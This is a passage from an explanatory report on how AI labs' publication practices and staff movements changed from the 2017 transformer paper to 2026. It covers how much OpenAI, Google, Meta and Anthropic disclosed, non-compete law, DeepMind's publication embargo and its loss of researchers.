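|---|---|
| General description of the method | 4.81 |
| Results | 4.63 |
| Detailed description of the method | 4.52 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 |
| Code | 3.74 |
| Training data | 3.54 |
| Trained model | 3.46 |

In the survey, 84% of respondents thought researchers must always share a general description of their method, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. OpenAI had made nearly the same distinction with GPT-2, which may be why withholding the model doesn't seem to have ruined its reputation. Of the companies in the survey, respondents on average trusted OpenAI most to develop AI in the public interest, though its lead over Microsoft was too small to mean much.

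These priorities make sense for science, because other researchers need to understand a method before they can test or improve it. But they also make the method the last thing anyone would consider withholding. By the standards of 2019, Google was right to publish the transformer, and would have been right to do so even if it had withheld the trained models.

Two of the practices tried or proposed in these years, limited early access and internal review, are still used in 2026, but mainly to decide when to release models. OpenAI (2025) reports that a committee of its board can delay a major release until any safety concerns are resolved. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), however, writes that the committee "supposedly" has the power to stop one.

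## How people and ideas moved from Google to the new labs, 2017 to 2026

The publication norms that researchers debated after GPT-2 covered papers, code and weights, but not the knowledge that employees take with them when they change jobs. Several of today's labs began when a few people left Google or OpenAI. These people could also read everything Google had published, so working out how much each lab owed to the transformer paper takes some care.

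### Two labs older than the paper

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it three years before the transformer appeared. DeepMind's researchers could have learned about the design from colleagues at Google even if nobody had published it, although DeepMind and Google Brain worked largely separately until Google merged them in April 2023. Google's money and computers allowed DeepMind to train Gopher, a transformer with 280 billion weights, which it described in December 2021.

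OpenAI had to rely on the paper when it built GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, because none of the transformer's inventors worked there until Łukasz Kaiser joined in 2021. But Sutskever had spent nearly three years at Google Brain before he helped to found OpenAI, and his work there on translation with neural networks made him unusually well prepared to see how the paper could be used.

### Cohere and Anthropic

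Aidan Gomez was a 20-year-old intern at Google when he worked on the transformer. In 2019 he founded Cohere in Toronto with Nick Frosst, who had also worked at Google, and Ivan Zhang. Cohere sells language models to businesses. In 2021 it agreed to train its models on Google's own chips.

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's research, left in December 2020, and several colleagues went with him. They said they wanted a lab that paid more attention to safety. Anthropic usually lists seven founders. Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had co-written the GPT-3 paper, and all but Clark had also co-written the paper on scaling laws. The other two are Daniela Amodei, who had managed OpenAI's safety and policy teams, and Chris Olah, who studied the inner workings of neural networks.

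The overlap is larger if we include early employees. Eight of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors and five of the scaling-law paper's ten also co-wrote Anthropic's first research paper. Any lab could read those two earlier papers, but the people who wrote them also knew which experiments had failed and how to keep a very large training run going when machines broke down. Anthropic still needed computers, and raised $124 million in May 2021 to start paying for them.

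In that first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues describe decoder-only transformers in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion weights. The largest has 64 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, so the formula that gave GPT-3's size gives 51.5 billion weights here (12 × 8,192² × 64). The model could use 8,192 tokens of earlier text, four times as many as GPT-3. Its training data included OpenWebText, a dataset that two students at Brown had built to copy GPT-2. The researchers were looking for ways to make such a model helpful, honest and harmless, and they changed little about its design.

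Three weeks later Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, in which Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no feed-forward networks. They worked out how the two-layer models continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose "Harry Potter" occurs early in a text and "Harry" occurs again later. An attention head in the first layer adds information about the previous token to each token's vector, so the vector for "Potter" records that it came after "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, a head in the second layer uses this information to find "Potter" and make it more probable as the next token. A one-layer model cannot do this, because the vectors don't yet contain information about previous tokens when its heads read them.

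### The labs of 2023

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, persuaded many investors that language models could make money. Another three important labs started within about eight months.

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mensch had worked on the language model Chinchilla at DeepMind, and Lample and Lacroix had worked on LLaMA at Meta. They raised €105 million within weeks, before they had a product. Their first model, Mistral 7B, came out that September. In each layer, a token can use only the 4,096 tokens before it, a version of the limit that "Attention Is All You Need" had suggested for long texts.

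When Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, he named eleven colleagues, at least seven of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind. The eleven also included Jimmy Ba, who co-invented the Adam training algorithm. Musk could pay for far more computing than most founders, and by late 2024 xAI had about 100,000 GPUs at one site in Memphis.

DeepSeek had much weaker personal ties to Google. Liang Wenfeng, who ran a Chinese hedge fund, founded it in Hangzhou in 2023. His fund had bought about 10,000 advanced NVIDIA GPUs before the United States restricted their export to China. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model had come back from abroad, but that doesn't seem true of the whole company. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced about 200 of its researchers in 2025 and found that roughly a quarter had studied or worked in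 the United States. More than half had never left China to study or work.

DeepSeek's researchers learned a great deal by reading. In their first paper on a language model, they wrote that its design largely followed LLaMA's. Meta's researchers had taken LLaMA's feed-forward step from a short paper that Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, published on his own in 2020. His version multiplies two sets of numbers, so that one set can strengthen or weaken the other. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, was able to use this improvement from California because it was described in published papers, and didn't have to hire anyone who had worked with Shazeer.

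### Why Google did not launch a chatbot first

Google had a good chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT. In January 2020 Daniel De Freitas, Quoc Le and other Google researchers described Meena, a transformer with 2.6 billion weights trained on social media conversations. People judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. "I don't know", for example, usually makes sense but would fit almost any conversation. The percentages of replies that met each criterion averaged 79% for Meena, 86% for humans and 56% for the best of the older chatbots.

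Google did not release a public demo of Meena, explaining in its announcement that it still had to address safety and bias problems. Shazeer joined the project and became convinced that chatbots were the future. According to a 2023 Wall Street Journal account, he and De Freitas wanted to release the chatbot to the public and add it to Google Assistant. Executives told them at least once that the chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The Financial Express article *Altman says he waited 10 years to work with Noam Shazeer* attributes the repeated refusals to corporate caution and fear for Google's reputation.

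Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters and imitations of famous ones. Shazeer later said that the risk to their brands kept large companies from launching anything fun.

Meena's successor, LaMDA, had 137 billion weights, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented it in May 2021. In August 2022, Google began letting small groups of the public try it in a few restricted settings. ChatGPT, which let users talk about almost anything, came out three months later, and Google declared a "code red" (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*).

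Google's leaders have given much the same explanation as Shazeer. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that Google had to move more cautiously than a small start-up because wrong answers would do more harm to its reputation. Pichai said in 2025 that people would not have accepted the chatbot from Google because it still had too many problems. Google co-founder Sergey Brin was more critical, telling a Stanford audience in December 2025 that the company had not invested enough in the transformer after publishing it, and had been too scared to release chatbots because they say dumb things.

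Large technology companies had some reason to be scared of releasing language models, because they were held to a higher standard than OpenAI. Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, and withdrew the public demonstration after three days because it produced convincing nonsense. In February 2023, Google's chatbot, Bard, made a mistake about a space telescope in an advertisement, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

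Google also had a commercial reason to wait, which its leaders have emphasised less. It makes most of its money from advertisements next to search results, and a chatbot that answers the question directly leaves fewer places to put them. It is hard to say how much this mattered before ChatGPT. Brin's account suggests Google hadn't taken chatbots seriously enough to worry much about losing advertising.

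Financial Express concludes that ChatGPT proved Shazeer right, and it did so on how many people wanted to use a chatbot. It is less clear whether Google was wrong to worry about safety. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy sued Character.AI, claiming that one of its chatbots had contributed to his suicide. The company has since stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

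### Where the eight authors went

All eight authors of the transformer paper had left Google by the end of 2023.

| Author | Left Google | First moved to | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | 2017 | NEAR, at first an AI company and later a blockchain | NEAR |
| Aidan Gomez | 2019 | Cohere | Chief executive of Cohere |
| Łukasz Kaiser | 2021 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | 2021 | Inceptive, which uses AI to design RNA medicines | Chief executive of Inceptive |
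| Ashish Vaswani | 2021 | Adept, which built AI agents for office software | NVIDIA, since June 2026 |
| Niki Parmar | 2021 | Adept | Anthropic |
| Noam Shazeer | 2021 | Character.AI | OpenAI, since June 2026 |
| Llion Jones | 2023 | Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo | Sakana AI |

"Attention Is All You Need" had eight authors, most of whom started companies. Only Kaiser went straight to one of Google's main competitors. Cohere has grown the most of the companies that are still independent. In April 2026 it bought the German developer Aleph Alpha, and the combined company was worth about $20 billion. Vaswani and Parmar left Adept to found Essential AI. Parmar later moved to Anthropic, and NVIDIA hired Vaswani and the rest of the Essential AI team in June 2026. Axios treats that deal as ordinary start-up consolidation.

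Shazeer was the only one of the eight to return to Google. In August 2024 Google paid to license Character.AI's technology and rehired him, De Freitas and part of their team. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint* puts the price at $2.7 billion and reports that Google wanted their help with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The Jewish Chronicle's *Who is the Orthodox Jewish AI genius* reports that about 30 employees moved with Shazeer, who reportedly earned between $750 million and $1 billion.

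Google paid less than $90 million per person ($2.7 billion divided by 30), because the money also covered the licence and went partly to Character.AI's investors. But Google already had the transformer and thousands of engineers who understood it, so it must have thought Shazeer's judgement was worth a great deal beyond his published work.

Shazeer stayed for less than two years. He was leading Gemini's development with Dean and Oriol Vinyals when he announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. He now leads its research on model architecture, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*. Sam Altman wrote that Shazeer was one of the people he had most wanted to work with since OpenAI began, and that it "only took 10 years."

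### What California law allows

In many places, an employer can ask new staff to sign a non-compete agreement, a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after they leave. California has refused to enforce almost all such agreements since 1872, so Shazeer could leave Google for its closest competitor, and the Anthropic group could leave OpenAI and immediately start a similar lab.

The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the computer industry around Boston, where courts did enforce them. Engineers in California changed jobs often and took their knowledge with them. Each company lost some secrets this way but gained some from other companies, and the industry as a whole moved faster.

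Silicon Valley differed from Boston in many other ways, so comparing the two proves little. In 2006, Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer addressed this problem by looking at other parts of California. They found that computer workers changed employers unusually often there too, which suggests that state law played a part, not just the culture of Silicon Valley. But they didn't find the same pattern in other industries, so the law may matter only where people already have good reasons to move.

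Michigan provides better evidence because it changed its law, apparently by accident. In 1985 it repealed an antitrust statute that had also banned non-competes. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to track inventors' moves between employers and compared Michigan with states that kept their bans. Inventors in Michigan became about 8% less likely to change employers. The effect was stronger for specialists whose skills are useful mainly to direct competitors. AI researchers are probably more like these specialists than the average inventor.

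Because employees' freedom to change jobs was expensive for employers, Google, Apple and several other companies secretly agreed, from about 2005, not to recruit each other's staff. The US Justice Department forced them to stop in 2010, and four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle a claim by their employees.

California does protect trade secrets, so an employee can't leave with confidential files. In 2018, Uber gave Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, shares worth about $245 million to settle a case about an engineer who had downloaded thousands of documents before he left. It is much harder to stop people using what they remember, especially when it can't easily be separated from their general skill. A court also couldn't order the most sought-after researchers to return what Axios says they offer beyond papers and code: judgement about which ideas to pursue,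 experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other scientists.

Google has more control over its staff in London. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind used non-competes of up to a year for some of its British employees, and Google replied that it used them selectively to protect its legitimate interests. Within a year, competitors may have published or rediscovered much of what a departing researcher knew. Non-competes don't stop people from eventually joining a competitor, however. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, left for Anthropic in the same week that Shazeer's move became public. Two other AlphaFold researchers in London, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also joined Anthropic.

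### The departures of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would step down as chief executive of DeepMind and become its chairman. Within minutes, news broke that Dean was leaving Google after 27 years. He was starting a company called Discovery Loop with Vinyals, Le and Sanjay Ghemawat, his co-author on the MapReduce paper. Shazeer had already left, so Google had lost all three leaders of Gemini, Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer, in about seven weeks.

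Dean's group did not join a competitor. According to Hindustan Times' *Google’s 30th employee and chief scientist Jeff Dean quits after 27 years*, Discovery Loop will try to automate machine learning, science and engineering, and Google is a founding investor. Google may therefore profit from what these four people do next, as it could not when the transformer's inventors left to start companies without it. (It did invest about $300 million in Anthropic in late 2022, and more later.)

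Nolan interviewed three current DeepMind engineers and one former employee about why people were leaving. They described large offers from competitors, exhaustion from 60-hour weeks, and frustration that Google had fallen behind in AI for writing software. Some colleagues wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Others objected to Google's agreement to let the US military use Gemini for classified work, and some former staff have complained about stricter rules on publishing. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that people often move between technology companies. Four anonymous sources are too few to show how common each reason was, and people who agree to talk to a reporter may be unhappier than the rest. But most of these reasons have little to do with sharing ideas, so Google could not have kept these researchers simply by keeping their papers secret.

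### Which labs needed the paper

No lab could have built a leading model from the transformer paper alone. Google is the clearest example, because OpenAI built GPT-3 first even though Google had the paper, the transformer's inventors, and more data and computing power. Whether the paper was necessary depends on the lab.

DeepMind didn't need Google to publish "Attention Is All You Need", since both belonged to the same company. OpenAI already had a language model and a plan for improving it, but no access to Google's unpublished work. Its researchers could have continued with recurrent networks, and GPT-1 would probably have been only somewhat worse. GPT-3 would have been much harder to build, because recurrent networks made poor use of long texts. OpenAI therefore needed the paper, or a similar one from somebody else, to build the models that made it a leading lab.

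Cohere and Character.AI are unusual because their co-founders, Gomez and Shazeer, had helped invent the transformer and already knew how it worked. But if Google had kept it as a trade secret, its lawyers could have tried to stop them from using it elsewhere. Publication made it much safer for the inventors to build companies on the transformer, though Google still had its patents.

Anthropic relied on the transformer paper mainly through OpenAI's earlier use of it. By 2021 a capable group could learn how to build a transformer from many sources, but very few people had trained a model as large as GPT-3. People with that experience mattered more to Anthropic than any single paper. The same is true of Mistral and xAI, whose founders had recently worked on large models at other companies. xAI also had Musk's money, and could hardly have caught up so quickly without it.

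Of the new labs, DeepSeek probably depended most on published research. It had enough GPUs and very good engineers, but few of those engineers could have learned the methods by working at an American lab. They needed the 2017 transformer paper and many later papers, including Meta's on LLaMA.

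## The labs stop describing their methods, 2020 to 2026

In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3 in enough detail for a wealthy competitor to start building its own version. In February 2023 Google told its researchers to hold back their papers. A month later OpenAI published a 98-page paper on GPT-4 that did not even give the model's size.

### GPT-3 as a paid service

The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), gives the number of layers, the length of the vectors and the main training settings for eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion weights. It also lists the sources of the training text. About 60% of the examples were from Common Crawl, 22% from pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from Wikipedia.

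Brown and colleagues even described a mistake. They had tried to remove any training text that also appeared in the tests they planned to use, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. But they described the books in the training data only as "internet-based", did not give the number of GPUs, and released neither the training code nor the weights.

Two weeks after the paper, OpenAI began offering the model through an API, a service that lets a customer's program send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the model's continuation. The service started as a free two-month trial for selected users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Customers needed OpenAI's approval before launching a product built on it. OpenAI asked them who would use the product and how freely those people could generate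 text, because it thought the easiest products to misuse were those that produced large amounts of text on any subject. It cut off customers for spam, harassment or deception. Tens of thousands of people applied for a separate programme for academics, which began with very few places. That September OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of releasing the model. The income would help pay for its research. Only large companies could afford to run such a big model, so a service would be more useful to small ones. And OpenAI could stop people from misusing a service, but could never take back published weights. The second reason doesn't explain why OpenAI kept the weights private, since it could have published them and offered a service too. The other two reasons, one commercial and one about safety, did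 not stop OpenAI from publishing the method in 2020.

In a later comment to the US government on open-weight models, OpenAI described GPT-3 as "much more capable than any previous language model on every benchmark". This exaggerates GPT-3's lead. In the paper's results, for example, GPT-3 chose the right ending for 87.7% of short stories, while an earlier system based on BERT did so for 91.8%.

OpenAI continued to publish important methods until early 2022. That March its researchers explained how they had trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. People wrote examples of good answers and ranked several answers from the model. A second network learned to predict their rankings, and the researchers trained the model to produce answers that this network scored highly. The technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, it published no paper,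 only a short announcement that it had used much the same technique.

### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report

The table compares what the developers disclosed about three systems when they published them.

| | Transformer (2017) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Full description with equations | Main dimensions, with small changes from GPT-2 | "Transformer-style" |
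| Size | 65 million and 213 million weights | Eight sizes, up to 175 billion weights | Withheld |
| Data | Public collections of translated sentences | Sources and proportions, but not the data or the names of the books | Public and licensed data, with no list of sources |
| Training computation | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations for the larger model | 3.1 × 10²³ operations | Withheld |
| Code | Training and evaluation code | No training code | Only a program for testing models |
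| Weights | Not in the paper, but cheap to reproduce | Private, with access through a service | Private, with access through a service |

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as reasons for omitting technical details. OpenAI said it would give more details to outside experts, who would advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

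Much of the report covers GPT-4's results, such as a score in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. One of the few technical results concerns predicting a model's loss before training it. OpenAI's researchers used this formula:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

C is the computation used for training, and c is the part of the loss that remains however large C is. The constants a and b determine how quickly the rest of the loss falls as C increases. The researchers estimated all three constants from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and the formula accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

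OpenAI had published the constants of its 2020 scaling law, but it withheld a, b and c for GPT-4. It also plotted computation as a fraction of GPT-4's, so the graph didn't show the actual amount. Competitors learned that they could predict the result of a large training run from small ones, but they had to work out the numbers themselves.

Sutskever discussed the decision with The Verge the next day (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time to build and that many companies wanted to do the same. He called safety "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but said it would become more important as models became capable of greater harm.

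When asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He expected that within a few years everyone would find it obvious that open-sourcing AI was unwise. His answer does not fit well with his 2016 email, in which he had treated openness as a temporary strategy and sharing less later as part of the plan.

Critics told Vincent that secrecy would make GPT-4 harder to use safely. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI said users needed to know what was missing from GPT-4's data, just as buyers of a self-driving car would want to know if it had never been trained in snow. Sutskever agreed that it would be good for more people to study the models, and pointed out that OpenAI gave some academic institutions access. Jess Whittlestone, who had written about publication norms after GPT-2, thought OpenAI had good reasons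 for its secrecy but worried about a few companies holding so much power. She wanted independent third parties to play a larger part in such decisions.

OpenAI may also have had a legal reason to hide its data, since artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing the developers of image generators over copyright. Sutskever said that OpenAI withheld the data for much the same reason it withheld the number of weights, because "training data is technology". He did not answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out that the data contained pirated material. That June the novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad sued OpenAI. Their lawyers cited the size of a book collection described in the 2020 GPT-3 paper to argue that the collection could only have come from pirate libraries.

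### Google's rules of 2023 and 2025

For years, Jeff Dean had encouraged his staff at Google to publish as freely as academics. At a meeting in February 2023, he told them to stop sharing their work until Google had turned it into products. He said that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. The Washington Post reported this, citing two people who knew about the meeting, and Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* reproduces part of the report.

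Google had worked in this order before with MapReduce, which its engineers were already using every day when they described it in 2004. Yahoo still benefited from the paper. But turning a discovery into a product can take years, and some discoveries never become one. If managers applied the new rule strictly, they could hold back a general method like the transformer indefinitely.

Google's papers on its own large models became less informative in spring 2023. In April 2022, its researchers had reported that the language model PaLM had 540 billion weights and was trained on 780 billion tokens with 6,144 chips. The PaLM 2 Technical Report, published in May 2023, withheld the model's size and the details of its architecture.

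In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. Researchers needed several approvals, and generative AI papers that the company considered strategic had to wait six months. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that three of the former scientists said the company was reluctant to publish anything that might help competitors or reveal weaknesses in Gemini.

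One researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer paper now, a remark also found in Mora's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to research.

A six-month embargo alone would have delayed the transformer preprint only from June to December 2017, when the team presented the paper at the conference. The researcher evidently thought that DeepMind would refuse to publish such a result, or at least would not publish it in a form that others could use.

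Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. Her company builds AI tools for scientists, so it benefits from free research. The reported embargo covered generative AI, not biology, but DeepMind had already become less open about AlphaFold. It withheld the code when it described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024, then released the code for academic use six months later, after many scientists had protested.

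### Meta and Anthropic

Meta kept describing its methods for longer than OpenAI or Google did. The first LLaMA paper, from February 2023, lists every source of training data with its share. The Llama 2 paper, from that July, describes the data only as a new mix from public sources. But the Llama 3 paper, from July 2024, gives the largest model's size (405 billion weights), the amount of text it was trained on (15.6 trillion tokens) and the computation used. It also includes practical details that papers usually leave out, such as how Meta kept up to 16,000 GPUs working together and how often training was unexpectedly interrupted (419 times in 54 days, mostly because of faulty hardware).

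Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote at the time that selling access to models was not Meta's business. It was not Google's business either in 2017, when Google published the transformer. Llama 4 came out in April 2025 with downloadable weights but no comparable paper, and three months later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Axios reported that Meta replaced Llama in April 2026 with a new line of models, beginning with Muse Spark. Meta still released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, that August, according to Hindustan Times.

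Anthropic said in March 2023 that it generally did not publish research that made AI more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. Its first research paper, in 2021, gave the dimensions of its largest model, but it has not done this for Claude. It does publish much of its work on safety, including some training methods. In 2022, for example, its researchers described how to train a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles.

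This policy also protects Anthropic from competitors, so on its own it is weak evidence of the company's motives. Anthropic's early handling of Claude is better evidence. By its own account, the company had trained a first version by spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, giving up the chance to launch a chatbot several months before ChatGPT.

### Counting papers

Counting papers is a poor way to measure this change. When the Washington Post checked Google's research website in 2023, it listed nearly 500 studies since 2019. OpenAI's listed 161 since 2016, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. These totals are weak evidence of which company was more open, because Google had many more researchers, and they do not show whether either company was publishing less than before. They also give a paper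 as important as the transformer paper the same weight as a minor experiment.

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to read all 56,800 papers published at five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. They checked each experimental paper for seven kinds of information that would help others repeat the work, such as code, public data and a description of the hardware. They also recorded whether any author worked in industry.

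The share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell noticeably. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports a 14% decline since 2020 in the percentage of papers with industry funding, although other researchers made more use of such papers. These declines are consistent with companies becoming more secretive, but companies did not necessarily publish fewer papers, since the five conferences published ten times as many papers overall in 2024 as in 2014. As a hypothetical example, if companies contributed to 400 of 1,000 papers in one year and 600 of 2,000 in a later year, their share would fall from 40% to 30% while their output rose by half.

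Coakley and colleagues also found that conference papers became more open during these years. The proportion with both code and public data rose from 11% to 64%, and since 2018 papers with industry authors have tended to be better documented than purely academic ones. The researchers estimate that outsiders could reproduce 64% of the 2024 papers, compared with 28% in 2014. For 2024, the calculation is:

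(0.64 × 86%) + (0.27 × 33%) ≈ 64%

Here 0.64 is the proportion of papers with code and public data, and 0.27 is the proportion with public data only. The percentages are the success rates from an earlier attempt to reproduce such papers, which succeeded with six of seven papers in the first group and five of fifteen in the second. These samples are small, so the estimate is very uncertain.

The labs could have become more secretive even as conference papers became more open. If a lab withholds a valuable method, there is no paper to count, and the papers it does publish may be well documented because their methods no longer give it an advantage. Coakley and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. Their data also groups OpenAI and Google with every other company and ends in 2024, before the reported embargo at DeepMind. It doesn't include documents like the GPT-4 report, which OpenAI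 published on its own. Measuring secrecy properly would require knowing how many papers each lab's researchers wanted to publish and how many the lab refused, and no lab releases these figures.

### Competition or safety?

OpenAI wrote in 2016 and 2018, before it sold anything, about publishing less for safety reasons, so it did not invent the safety argument in 2023 as an excuse. But that argument doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped describing its methods when it did.

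Competition explains the timing better than safety does. Within four months of ChatGPT's release, Dean had given his instruction and OpenAI had published the GPT-4 report. Dean reportedly complained about a competitor, and Sutskever ranked competition above safety as a reason for secrecy, although safety would have been the more flattering reason. This explanation also fits the trade-off Arora, Belenzon and Sheer described.

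In January 2025 DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download. Days later OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, as Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports. He favoured publishing more but said that not all his colleagues agreed. That August OpenAI released two open-weight models. Before the release, Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks had offered a commercial explanation in Fortune (2025). He thought that models were becoming less valuable than the applications built on them, and that an open-weight model would let OpenAI reach customers who didn't want to use its own service.

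OpenAI changed course and released open-weight models when the market moved toward them. A company guided mainly by safety should have become more cautious about releasing weights, because AI models had become much more capable since 2023. OpenAI did limit what it shared, keeping its best models private and disclosing little about the data behind the open ones.

Safety and commercial interests usually both favor keeping a method secret, because publishing a method that makes models more capable helps competitors and brings dangerous systems closer. The motives are easier to separate when a company withholds something harmless. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models performed worse than others. Publishing that work would not have made dangerous systems easier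 to build, so if the researchers were right, DeepMind was protecting its reputation.

### Did the new rules cost DeepMind researchers?

Secrecy should make recruitment harder if researchers care about publishing, as Stern found biologists did. In August 2026 the British company Zeki Data published figures that seem to support this. It used public information to follow 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the results.

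DeepMind made 49% of the hires that Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but 18.6% in 2025–26. Worldwide, it hired about twelve people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. The ratio was 3 for Meta in 2025, 5.7 for OpenAI and 22 for Anthropic. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, observed that DeepMind's decline coincided with its stricter publication rules, and his researchers think the rules may have made it less attractive.

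Some of these figures make DeepMind look worse than they should. Its share of hires can fall simply because its competitors are growing. The ratio of arrivals to departures also depends heavily on growth. According to Zeki, Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by 152% a year and DeepMind's by 27%. Suppose each lab starts a year with 100 of these staff and loses ten. To grow at these rates, Anthropic must hire 162 people and DeepMind 37, so their ratios are about 16 and 4 even though their staff are equally likely to leave.

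Nolan also reports a "net loss" in language models and related systems, because 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind in the past year specialised in them, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. These percentages don't show a net loss, because the number of people who joined may differ from the number who left. If two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind would have gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. It may still have lost its best ones, which a headcount wouldn't show.

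Even if the decline is real, it could have several causes besides the large offers and long hours that DeepMind engineers had described. Google had also moved many researchers from long-term science to Gemini. One former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research lab were "suddenly" asked to build products. Google's position in the race also changed, as Fortune (2026) reports that Gemini 3 beat all its rivals in late 2025 but that Google's models then fell behind again. Because these changes happened in the same three years as the new rules, Zeki cannot separate their effects by comparing dates.

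Where researchers went after leaving DeepMind also suggests that publication rules were not the main cause. In the year to August 2026, 25% of them went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, neither of which describes how it builds its best models. People who cared most about publishing their methods would be unlikely to choose either. The rules may still have contributed, because a researcher who could no longer publish freely at DeepMind had less reason to turn down a higher salary at another secretive lab. To test this, Zeki would need to compare departure rates between DeepMind researchers whose papers fell under the embargo and similar colleagues whose papers did not.

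## What if Google had kept the transformer secret? The evidence on rediscovery and copying

If Google had started using the transformer in its own products in June 2017 without telling anyone how it worked, other researchers might have found the same design within months or kept improving recurrent networks for years. We can't know which, but we can look at how close other groups were, how much computation the design saved, and how quickly competitors caught up in two later cases where OpenAI disclosed less than Google had.

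### How close other groups were

By early 2017 most of the transformer's parts were public. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had published attention in 2014 as an addition to a recurrent network. Vaswani and colleagues cite four later papers that used self-attention for tasks including reading comprehension and summarising. One of these, by Ankur Parikh and three colleagues in 2016, described a model that had no recurrent network in its basic version. The model used attention to match the words of two sentences and predict whether one followed from the other. With fewer than 600,000 weights, it slightly beat a recurrent network about six times its size.

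Parikh's paper is weaker evidence than it first appears that outsiders could have come up with the transformer, because he and his colleagues worked at Google. One of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, later proposed the transformer. But the paper was public, so outsiders could have read it and had the same idea.

Facebook was probably the closest competitor. In May 2017, its researchers published a translation system that used convolutions instead of recurrence. Like the transformer, it used attention in every decoder layer and gave each position in the sentence its own vector. To get from there to a transformer, someone at Facebook would have had to try replacing the convolutions with self-attention and get the details right.

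These are the figures Vaswani and colleagues gave for single models when they compared the leading systems, with BLEU scores for both languages and the number of arithmetic operations needed to train each German model.

| System | Developer | German | French | Operations (German) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteNet | DeepMind | 23.75 | not given | not given |
| GNMT | Google | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
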